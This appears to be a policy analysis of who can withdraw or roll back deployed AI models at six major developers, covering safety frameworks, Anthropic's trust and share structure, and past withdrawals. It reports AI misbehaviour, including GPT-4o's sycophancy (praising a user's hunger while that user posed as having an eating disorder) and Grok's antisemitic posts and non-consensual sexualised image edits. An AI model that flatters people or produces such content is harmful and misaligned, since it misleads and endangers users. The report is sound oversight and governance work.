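The previous generation of the policy was much more definite. It matched dangerous abilities to sets of required safeguards, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, includes filters intended to stop people with basic technical training from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model turned out to need ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic couldn't put in place immediately.

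The chief executive and the RSO could first approve quicker substitutes, such as blocking certain answers or passing requests on a dangerous subject to a weaker model. The promise to "de-deploy" a model applied only if those were not enough, and the original model could return once the proper safeguards were ready. In Version 2.2, the company also committed to running exercises and preparing for emergencies, including those that would require it to restrict access to a deployed model.

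Version 3.0 replaced this system in February 2026. The current edition differs most on what happens when safeguards fall short.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A live model's safeguards fall short | Bring the risk down to an acceptable level promptly | Report the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it |
| Milder measures are not enough | Withdraw the model and substitute a less capable one | No fixed response, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |
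| Emergency involving a live model | Prepare procedures and run exercises | No matching commitment in the policy |

Anthropic still promises to keep some safeguards, including protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. It also promises to follow the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or disclose noteworthy departures from them. But it no longer promises to take a model down if those safeguards fail.

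Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked, improve what had not, and make its decisions more transparent. The main reason the policy gives is a collective action problem, since the danger to the world depends on what every leading developer does. If one company pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it would do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

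In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concludes from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

Anthropic's argument is fairly strong for training new models, where a long pause could leave a careful company with little influence, but it is weaker for withdrawing deployed ones. If Anthropic withdrew one model for a week, it would lose money and goodwill but keep the weights, its researchers and most of its other products. Under version 2.2, it would also have given customers an older model in the meantime. The company could have kept its promise to withdraw models even while dropping its promise to pause development.

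A fixed rule can force a company to cut off hospitals or security teams over a danger that better filters would have contained. Anthropic's old rule reduced that risk by requiring withdrawal only after milder measures had failed. There is still a reasonable case for flexibility, because nobody in 2023 or 2025 could foresee every situation, but two executives with large shareholdings would find the decision to withdraw a model hardest after milder measures had failed.

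Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause at all. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to do so "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate", and said this had always been true. But Anthropic needed no policy to be free to stop selling its own product. With the old wording, customers, staff and directors knew what to expect, and someone inside the company had a commitment to point to.

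The current policy contains two commitments to delay. Both concern models that can automate AI research, either by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or by dramatically speeding up progress. If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

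Neither commitment applies when a close competitor is careless, the situation that most worries Anthropic. Both are also commitments to "delay" deployment, a word that fits a planned launch better than a model already in use.

### Emergencies between Risk Reports

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also covers how the company responds to safety incidents. The RSP leaves legal requirements of this kind to separate documents. It doesn't give anyone delegated authority to stop a model, so if a duty manager at Anthropic has standing permission to suspend a live model, that permission comes from somewhere else.

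In October 2024, Anthropic described how it planned to handle a common emergency, in which users discover a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Monitoring software or an outside researcher would detect the jailbreak, and staff would start work on a patch. If they couldn't patch it immediately, they would change the standing instructions that the model receives with each request to reinforce its limits. Human reviewers would handle unclear cases. The company would then retrain its filters on the new attack.

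All of these measures leave the model running, which is sensible for most jailbreaks, and engineers can probably take them within hours. The same plans suggest that a lone engineer would struggle to take the model offline. Anthropic intended to require authorisation from several people for access to model weights, and a security review for changes to its infrastructure. As at OpenAI, such rules could slow a shutdown unless the company makes an exception for emergencies. Anthropic called the plans non-binding, and they are now two years old.

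Anthropic has withdrawn models under outside pressure. In June 2026, it took its Mythos and Fable models offline for a time during a dispute with the US government over cybersecurity, 杨 reports in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*.

### One share that elects a majority of the board

The two executives answer to a board that Anthropic designed to depend less on investors than most boards do. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created the trust because it did not think its status as a public benefit corporation was enough. The trust is meant to give directors a reason to take the public interest seriously when their decisions could have effects far beyond the company.

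The Trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its management and investors. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). In late October, one seat was empty, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had been a trustee in July, was no longer on the Trust.

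The Trust's power comes from a single share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 as the company prepared to sell stock to the public, lists five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elect and remove the directors who form a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | Cast 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors |
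| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | Share the other 49.9% of those votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Vote on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The founders vote their special share as a block. If a majority of them cannot agree, the share is voted the way Class A shareholders voted. It expires once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

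Outside investors therefore have very little say over whether Anthropic withdraws a model. They can sell their shares, and the board will notice if the price falls, but they cannot replace the directors responsible. That should make a costly withdrawal easier than it would be at an ordinary listed company. But investors who thought Anthropic was running a dangerous model could not elect directors to withdraw it.

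The Trust's Class T share carries a vote on electing and removing directors, but not on other matters that go to stockholders generally. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, suggests broader powers when it describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) cites the company's certificate of incorporation to show that, before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the Trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Advance notice gives trustees time to press their directors to object. Keeping an existing model in service would not trigger that kind of notice, because the model is not being transferred.

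The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. The Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elected both men. Whether they could order a withdrawal themselves depends on what the full board has delegated to them. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Anthropic's committee is not known to have delayed a model.

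### Is the Trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the Trust could elect most of the board, argued that outsiders had no good reason to believe in the Trust's authority. Stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. Anthropic had not published the terms for doing so, and had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If a large enough group of stockholders could remove the trustees' powers, the trustees might avoid any decision that would provoke that group.

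According to Anthropic's description of the Trust, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company calls this a failsafe, since an experiment with five self-selecting trustees could go badly wrong. In June 2026, Fortune reported on a Harvard law paper that described Anthropic's structure as better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement.

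The Trust has become harder to dismiss since the essay appeared. Its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, and it has gained the right to regular briefings, to outside reviews and to a say in cases that rest on marginal risk. In the pre-listing certificate, loops found no provision that would let stockholders convert the Trust's share into an ordinary one on their own. Conversion would have required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. Any override would therefore have to come from the agreement that governs the Trust, which was not public when loops wrote in October.

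The majority did not last long, though. Jay Kreps, one of the directors elected by the Trust, resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by October 7. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, who is the company's president and chairs the board. The chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So if a vote on a suspect model had split along those lines, Amodei would have cast the deciding vote on his own decision. The trustees could have changed this by filling the seat.

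The stock-market listing has also changed who could overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees can do so together, presumably because this is one of the limited matters on which Class E shares carry a vote. The essay's concern was investors who wanted higher profits, but public investors now hold less than half of the ordinary votes and would struggle to overrule anyone. The founders pose a different problem because Amodei and Kaplan are two of the seven. The people who decided to keep a model running would therefore also be among those who could overturn the trustees' attempt to stop it.

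The founders couldn't do so by themselves. At least four of them would have to agree on how to cast their share of the votes, and they would need support from the workforce. Many employees joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they might well side with the trustees in a dispute over a dangerous model. But employees also own stock, and many would trust the founders' judgment over that of outsiders.

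Mowshowitz also objects that the LTBT looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees in October came from AI safety research. They have plenty of experience running institutions, and Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through a financial crisis, which is probably useful preparation for an emergency with incomplete information. But they would have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside reviewers for technical questions, such as whether a filter can hold against determined attackers.

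The Trust has some power if it keeps its seats filled and most of the founders or employees accept its decisions. As far as is publicly known, it has never removed a director or tried to force a safety decision on management, so its authority in a dispute is untested.

### How the trustees could force a withdrawal

If Amodei and Kaplan decide in a Risk Report to keep a model in service, and the trustees receive the report and conclude that the model is too dangerous, the trustees cannot order anyone to switch it off. They could ask the two executives to reconsider, and the request would have some influence because the trustees choose most of the board. They could also request an outside review, but that would take five weeks.

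The trustees' next step would be to persuade the directors they had elected. If all four of the Trust's seats on the seven-member board were filled, those directors would normally make a quorum and a majority on their own, and could instruct Amodei to withdraw the model. If one seat were empty, three directors would not be enough for a quorum or a majority, so the trustees would first have to find a fourth.

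The Trust's directors might disagree with the trustees. Once elected, directors owe their duties to the company, so the trustees can't tell them how to vote. But the trustees can remove those directors and choose people who seem more likely to see the danger. Because the Trust owns the only Class T share, it could probably do this by signing a document instead of calling a stockholders' meeting, unless Anthropic's certificate or the Trust's own agreements require something slower. loops notes that a separate voting agreement, also unpublished in October, might restrict whom the Trust can elect.

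The trustees would have to agree among themselves, then find candidates willing to join the board of a $1.5 trillion company during a crisis. The new directors would need time to review the evidence before voting. If the trustees had candidates ready and everyone moved quickly, this might take a few days. The long vacancy after Kreps left suggests it could take months.

If the new majority gave the order and Amodei refused, the directors could dismiss him as chief executive and appoint someone who would obey it. The founders and employees might try to overrule the Trust afterwards. But organising a vote of the workforce takes time, and if the board's order had already been carried out, the model would be offline in the meantime.

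## Who decides at Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft?

Meta assigns the decision to deploy its most advanced models to its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. Microsoft gives the decision to executive officers it does not identify, and Google gives it to an unspecified "governance function". xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, does not disclose who decides, but it is the only one of the four whose safety framework explicitly provides for shutting down a running system.

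All four companies develop AI inside a larger business. Google, Meta and Microsoft build their models into search, social networks and office software, and xAI now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. A parent company's chief executive could presumably order any of these models offline under the general authority granted by the board. The frameworks cover the narrower questions of who must approve a model that might cause severe harm and what the company does if the danger appears later.

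### Google's unidentified governance function

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops the Gemini models. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released on April 17, appears to be the latest. Staff test whether a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, an ability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards, such as giving people with modest resources real help with a biological weapon. Version 3.1 adds a lower set of thresholds, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

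If a model reaches either kind of threshold, staff build safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. For a critical level they also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is now acceptable. As in version 3.0, the governance function must accept the remaining risk before Google releases the model to outsiders. If the model might escape human control or greatly accelerate AI research, risky uses inside Google, such as automating that research, need the same approval.

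The governance function can therefore refuse a release, but Google does not disclose who belongs to it, who appoints them or whether a senior executive can overrule them. The February 2025 edition listed Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of bodies that would approve Google's response to a model nearing a threshold. The current edition has a new governance section that describes responsibilities as "clearly defined" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, but it names no council. Flynn, King and Dragan announced the previous version on Google DeepMind's behalf in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), but the framework gives none of them a formal role.

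A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the lower thresholds and stronger security but calls the governance section thin. That criticism seems fair. A company could publish job titles rather than names, as Meta does, to avoid rewriting its policy every time someone changes jobs.

Google applies its risk process before and after deployment. It must test a new model for dangerous abilities before the first external release, but it repeats the full test on a later version only if that version's added capabilities could undermine the original reasons for accepting the risk. An unchanged model can become more dangerous without triggering a retest, for instance if users find a better way of prompting it. Google relies on monitoring to catch such cases, and the governance function reviews material changes to a safety case.

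The only results that Google lists for this review are further updates to the risk assessment or the safety case. Its framework sets no deadline for the review and doesn't explicitly let the reviewers demand a withdrawal. There is still a good argument that they can, because Google describes the process as a way to ensure that risk "remains at acceptable levels", and it could hardly do that if the reviewers had to leave an unacceptable model in service.

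Google is more definite about models that may be able to evade basic oversight. It periodically reassesses these models, including their use by its own staff. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google promises to add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, but doesn't promise to stop using the model.

The governance function also has some discretion over what counts as acceptable. Like Anthropic's leaders, it may consider how little a model adds to the danger from competitors' products, but Google requires no extra approval when the function relies heavily on this argument. If a competitor releases a poorly protected model after Gemini launches, Google has a new reason to keep a suspect version of Gemini running.

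### Who runs Gemini as a product?

Most problems with a chatbot fall well short of the framework's thresholds. Google (2026) describes separate policies and testing for its products, covering topics such as child safety, sexual content and medical information. Product managers are more likely than a council on severe risks to deal with these problems. When Google suspended Gemini's images of people in February 2024, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president whose responsibilities included search, published the explanation. This suggests that the product side handled the decision, although it doesn't show who made it.

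That October, Google moved the Gemini app's team into Google DeepMind. This put the model and its best-known product under the laboratory's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who answered to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis could probably have the app taken down quickly. But Gemini models also run in Google's search engine, office software and cloud service, which other executives manage, so removing a model from every Google product would take either an order from Pichai or the agreement of several of his deputies.

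### Meta's chief AI officer

Meta changed its leadership before it changed its framework. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rebuilt the company's AI organisation after the disappointing release of its Llama 4 model in 2025. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, largely to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and some of the best people from its safety and evaluation team. Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and head of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs.

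Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 7, 2026, makes the chief AI officer, Wang's post, and the lower-ranking Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for decisions about catastrophic risk. Together they rate the risk each new model would pose without safeguards as critical, high, or no more than moderate. The rating determines how closely Meta must guard the model's weights and what safeguards the model needs. After staff have added the safeguards and assessed the remaining risk, the chief AI officer "or" the director can ask for more tests, require improvements or approve deployment.

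A later passage requires the chief AI officer's approval for deployment, which is hard to reconcile with the first. Read literally, the first passage lets either official approve a model alone, whereas Anthropic requires two signatures. The later passage gives Wang the final decision, while the director prepares the evidence and carries out the process. This reading is more plausible because Wang supervises the director. A director who considered a model unsafe could argue against deployment and probably delay it, but would struggle to prevent it if Wang disagreed.

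Meta also replaced the strictest wording in its first framework, published in February 2025. The response to a critical risk changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response to a high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". In both cases, Meta must first show that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This may be a smaller retreat than it sounds, since few companies would hold back a model indefinitely once its safeguards worked. Meta also made the high and critical ratings easier to reach. A model used to qualify if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, but now it generally needs only to "substantially contribute" to one. More models should therefore receive these ratings, but their release depends more on whether Wang and the director judge the safeguards good enough.

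Meta promises to keep monitoring after launch whether its protections against chemical and biological misuse work, and it may re-evaluate safeguards periodically. If a model is involved in a major incident, Meta will promptly update its preparedness report, the public account of the model's risks and safeguards. Meta also has an incident response programme for identifying problems and reporting critical ones. It doesn't explain who may suspend a model during an incident, or how soon. Wang presumably could suspend one, since deployment needs his approval.

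Others at Meta have some influence over Wang. The company requires a risk review before any launch, an internal governance team periodically examines how staff manage risk, and the board oversees product and regulatory compliance. None of these checks includes explicit power to order a model offline. Zuckerberg could overrule Wang, and few people could overrule Zuckerberg because he controls most shareholder votes.

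### What can Meta withdraw once it has published the weights?

Meta's framework distinguishes five forms of deployment, and they leave the company with very different amounts of control.

| Form of deployment | Who gets the model | What Meta can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Meta's staff | All access |
| Limited | A few vetted outsiders | All access, unless they hold their own copies |
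| Controlled | A small percentage of product users | All access |
| Closed release | Users of Meta's products generally | All access |
| Open release | Anyone who downloads the weights | Meta's own service and downloads from its site |

Once Meta approves an open release, it can't control the copies people download, and it takes some account of this in its testing. For a closed model, its testers imitate attackers who can only send requests to the service. For an open model, they also consider attackers who retrain it to change its behaviour, and Meta trains the model in dangerous subjects to estimate how capable it could become. These tests are useful, but they can't cover every technique that someone may invent later.

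A company can reduce the danger by running a model as a closed service for some months before publishing its weights, because during that time it can still withdraw the model everywhere. At Meta, Wang can still switch off any model that the company keeps closed. Meta's framework requires a new risk report when a model moves from closed to open release, but it sets no minimum period of closed service. Zuckerberg has become more cautious about publishing weights. According to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*, he cited "novel safety concerns" and wrote that Meta must be careful about what it makes open.

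### xAI's option to shut a system down

xAI (2026) put the latest known edition of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* into effect on June 30. It is more explicit about live systems than the frameworks of Google, Meta or Microsoft. In a critical incident, xAI may first cut off the accounts involved. If leaving a system running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the likelihood of a risk, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" until it has a more targeted response. Afterwards it may investigate what went wrong and change its practices.

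This provision covers a running system, so it doesn't raise the question of whether a power over "release" ends at launch. But it permits xAI to act without requiring it to. The word "unjustifiably" also lets xAI leave a dangerous system running if it thinks the benefits are large enough. The provision covers only a temporary shutdown, and xAI doesn't explain what happens if no targeted response works.

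xAI's grounds for shutting down a system are now broader than they were in 2025. The August edition (xAI, 2025) and the December edition (xAI, 2025) allowed a shutdown only if a running system made a "catastrophic event" more likely. The 2026 edition refers only to "a risk", so the decision-maker no longer has to foresee a catastrophe before stopping Grok.

Other changes made the framework vaguer. The 2025 editions set two numerical conditions for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and had to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second condition was very lenient, but anyone with the test results could check whether xAI had met it. The 2026 edition has no such figures. Under it, xAI will deploy a model, or continue with its "use", only if the company considers the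 risks acceptable. If "use" includes models already in service, xAI would have to stop a model once it judged the risks unacceptable, which goes further than the shutdown option.

xAI assigns each risk to a "risk owner", who is responsible for reducing it and watching for incidents. Owners may learn of trouble from automated alerts, staff, users or public comments on X, Musk's social network. In December 2025 they also had to carry out periodic audits of whether the company was following its framework, but xAI dropped that duty from their description in June. The company has never identified the owners in these documents. Nor does it explain whether they may shut a system down themselves or must ask someone else, so they may have delegated stop authority or merely the job of raising the alarm.

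xAI reassesses its models fully at least once a year, and may run smaller evaluations after a serious incident or when it has reason to think the risks have changed. It sets no deadline for responding to an incident.

### Who decides at xAI under SpaceX?

Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in February 2026 (Condon and O'Brien, 2026, *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*). In May he announced that he would dissolve xAI as a separate company and offer its products under the name SpaceXAI (Republic World, *Musk Says xAI Will Be Dissolved as Separate Company*). The framework that took effect in June still belongs to "xAI LLC", and it doesn't explain how the risk owners fit into SpaceX. Musk has since said that the unit will be renamed SpaceXSI, but as of October he had set no date (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*).

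Several people who might have argued with Musk about safety have left xAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus* that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety work, announced his departure in February. Wayt (2026) reports in *SpaceX and xAI* that by May every co-founder except Musk had left, and Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX senior vice president, was running xAI. Nicolls probably has the authority to take Grok offline in an emergency, but neither company has published what he may do without asking Musk.

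Musk, as SpaceX's chief executive, almost certainly has the final decision, and he involves himself in how xAI works. In February he divided it into four product areas and told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He was talking about competition rather than emergencies, so the remark is little guide to how he would respond to a dangerous model. But it would not encourage a risk owner to recommend a shutdown on uncertain evidence.

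This concentration of authority could make a withdrawal very fast, because Musk could order one without convening a committee. It also means that no identifiable person or body inside the AI business could stop Grok against his wishes.

In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The index covers many aspects of safety, including risk assessment and governance, so it is only indirect evidence of how well either company could withdraw a model.

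### Microsoft's executive officers

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) shares its title with OpenAI's later document but is more specific about who approves a model. Microsoft first tests its most advanced models on general skills such as reasoning, software engineering and planning. If a model performs at the frontier, staff examine it for specific dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and rate each as low, medium, high or critical. If any danger is rated high or critical, the model needs safeguards that bring the rating down to medium or low.

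Staff then send the results to the "Executive Officers" responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, with a recommendation on deployment. The recommendation must show that the safeguards are adequate and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers or their delegates make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff tried in good faith to find out what the model could do, which gives them a reason to question a convenient test result.

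Microsoft doesn't disclose which officers these are, how many must agree or how far down they may delegate. A delegate could decide faster than a busy executive, but might be reluctant to interrupt a major product without checking first. The company's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to Microsoft's practices under the framework before the company adopts them, but has no separate power over individual models. Internal auditors and the board also oversee the framework, but Microsoft doesn't say when either could reverse a deployment decision.

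The framework applies to deployed models mainly through repeat testing. Microsoft runs the general tests at least every six months to see whether new tools or further training have made a model more capable. It repeats the deeper assessment if a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, for example because customers can now fine-tune it.

If one of these assessments showed that a live model could help an amateur disable a power grid, staff would try stronger safeguards and rate the model again. If no safeguards were sufficient, Microsoft promises that it "will pause development and deployment" until better ones exist. The more natural reading is that Microsoft would have to suspend the live model, because it commits to reassessing deployed models under the same framework, and continuing to serve a model could hardly be described as pausing its deployment. However, the promise appears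 in a passage about assessing models after safeguards are in place, and Microsoft may have written it mainly with unreleased models in mind.

On that reading, Microsoft's commitment is firmer than xAI's, because Microsoft says it "will" pause, while xAI says only that it "may" shut down. xAI's wording is clearer about which systems it covers. Neither company specifies who would give the order, though at Microsoft the officers who approve deployments are the obvious candidates.

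Microsoft also offers its customers models from other companies, including OpenAI. The framework covers an outside model only if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Otherwise, Microsoft's broader AI governance programme applies. Microsoft could presumably stop offering an OpenAI model through its own services, but that would not remove the model from ChatGPT.

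Microsoft promises to investigate serious incidents, notify regulators and affected customers where appropriate, and fix the problem. It sets no deadline for taking a model offline and doesn't identify any staff who may do so without approval.

### The six companies compared

The table covers severe risks under each company's latest known framework, along with OpenAI's commitments to Delaware. "Not stated" means the published documents do not answer the question, though the company may well have an internal rule.

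| Company | Who decides | Who can refuse or overrule | Does the power reach deployed models? | How soon must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designate | The board can reverse decisions; its safety committee can halt releases | Yes for the chief executive and board; unclear for the committee | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | The board; also the Long-Term Benefit Trust in some cases | Yes, but with no duty to withdraw | Not stated; risk reports every three to six months |
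| Google | An unidentified "governance function" | Not stated | It reviews changes to safety cases; withdrawal not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Chief AI officer, possibly also the Director of Alignment and Risk | Not stated; the board has oversight | Monitoring and incident response; withdrawal not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | Not stated; unnamed risk owners monitor incidents | Not stated | Yes, it "may" temporarily shut down a system | Not stated |
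| Microsoft | Unnamed executive officers or their delegates | Not stated; the board has oversight | Probably, through its promise to pause deployment | Not stated; general tests at least every six months |

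## How quickly have companies withdrawn or rolled back live models?

None of the six companies publishes a deadline for withdrawing a dangerous model, but they have withdrawn or restricted enough live systems to show how long it takes in practice. Anthropic shut off its Fable 5 model within five hours of a government order in June 2026. OpenAI took about a day to replace a version of GPT-4o that flattered users in April 2025. Companies have often taken longer to notice a fault and decide to act than to carry out the decision, and they have rarely disclosed who made it.

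### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is probably the fullest public account of a rollback at a major AI company. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and then made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. The April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked useful when staff tested them separately. One was a new reward signal, a score used to train the model during reinforcement learning, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People often reward agreement, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

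Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experienced staff to talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares responses to two versions. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

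The ratings were a poor way to detect this fault, because people may well rate a model highly when it flatters them. OpenAI had also used the same kind of rating to train the model.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Over the next two days, staff monitored how people used it and read their feedback. Some of the replies users reported were troubling. In an example that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* takes from Bloomberg, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT responded by celebrating hunger.

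By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Altman acknowledged the problem on X that day and promised fixes. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. They could do this quickly because it did not involve changing the model's weights, but for the same reason it could reduce but not remove the flattery the model had learned in training.

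On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday, Altman posted that free users had the old version again and paying users were still waiting.

Users therefore had the faulty version for about three days before the stopgap, and for four or five days before the rollback reached everyone. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. After recognising the problem, OpenAI applied the stopgap in less than a day and finished the rollback in about two days.

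OpenAI writes that "we" made all these decisions. Altman's posts show that he knew about the problem by Sunday and supported a fix, but not that he gave the order. The flattery fell far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm, so a product manager or a senior engineer could have made the decision without involving the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's account does not mention the board or its Safety and Security Committee.

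Afterwards, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements looked good, and to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes might prevent a similar mistake, but OpenAI set no target for how quickly it would reverse the next one.

### Earlier withdrawals by Meta and Google

Meta put a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, online on November 15, 2022. Users soon showed that it could write authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta took the demonstration down on November 17. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, announced on Twitter that it was offline, but the company did not say who had decided to remove it. Meta had also published the model's weights, so researchers could keep using Galactica on their own machines.

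Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. About three weeks later, complaints spread that it was drawing historically implausible people, such as Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. On February 22, a day or two after the complaints began to spread, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people but left the rest of it running. Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, published an explanation the next day that didn't identify who had ordered the suspension. Google began restoring the feature in late August, about six months later.

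### Grok's suspended functions

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to echo extremist posts and praise Hitler in its public replies on X. In a statement quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts*, xAI traced the problem to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update changed code that prepares requests for the chatbot and accidentally restored some old instructions.

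The problem became critical the next day, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The faulty code was active for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on July 8, and xAI took the chatbot on X offline that day. That evening, Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported the company's response. A post from Grok's account said that xAI was deleting posts and had started to block hate speech before Grok could publish it. The underlying model was not at fault, so xAI could fix the problem by removing the faulty code. The company published an explanation and apology later that week but did not name a decision-maker.

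xAI moved much more slowly the following winter. From late December 2025, people on X used Grok to edit photographs of women and children so that they appeared in bikinis or transparent clothing. Researchers found that it was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour, according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. On January 9, 2026, roughly two weeks after the surge began, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers.

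TechSpot reported that the limit stopped free users only when they made a request in a public reply to Grok. They could still edit images on X's desktop site, in X's app by pressing and holding a picture, or in the separate Grok app. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia followed a day later.

On January 14, X's safety team announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. It would also block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, DW reported. Musk invited people to try to break the new restrictions. The team also repeated that only subscribers could create or edit images with Grok, but The Washington Times (2026) found the next afternoon that free users could still edit images.

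The date of an announcement is therefore an unreliable guide to when a restriction takes effect, particularly if users can reach the same function in several ways. In July, when Grok behaved in a way xAI had never intended, the company stopped it the same day. xAI took longer to restrict the image editor in January, probably less because of any technical difficulty than because the editor was doing what users asked, and the company first had to accept that a feature it had chosen to offer was the problem.

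### The removal and return of GPT-4o

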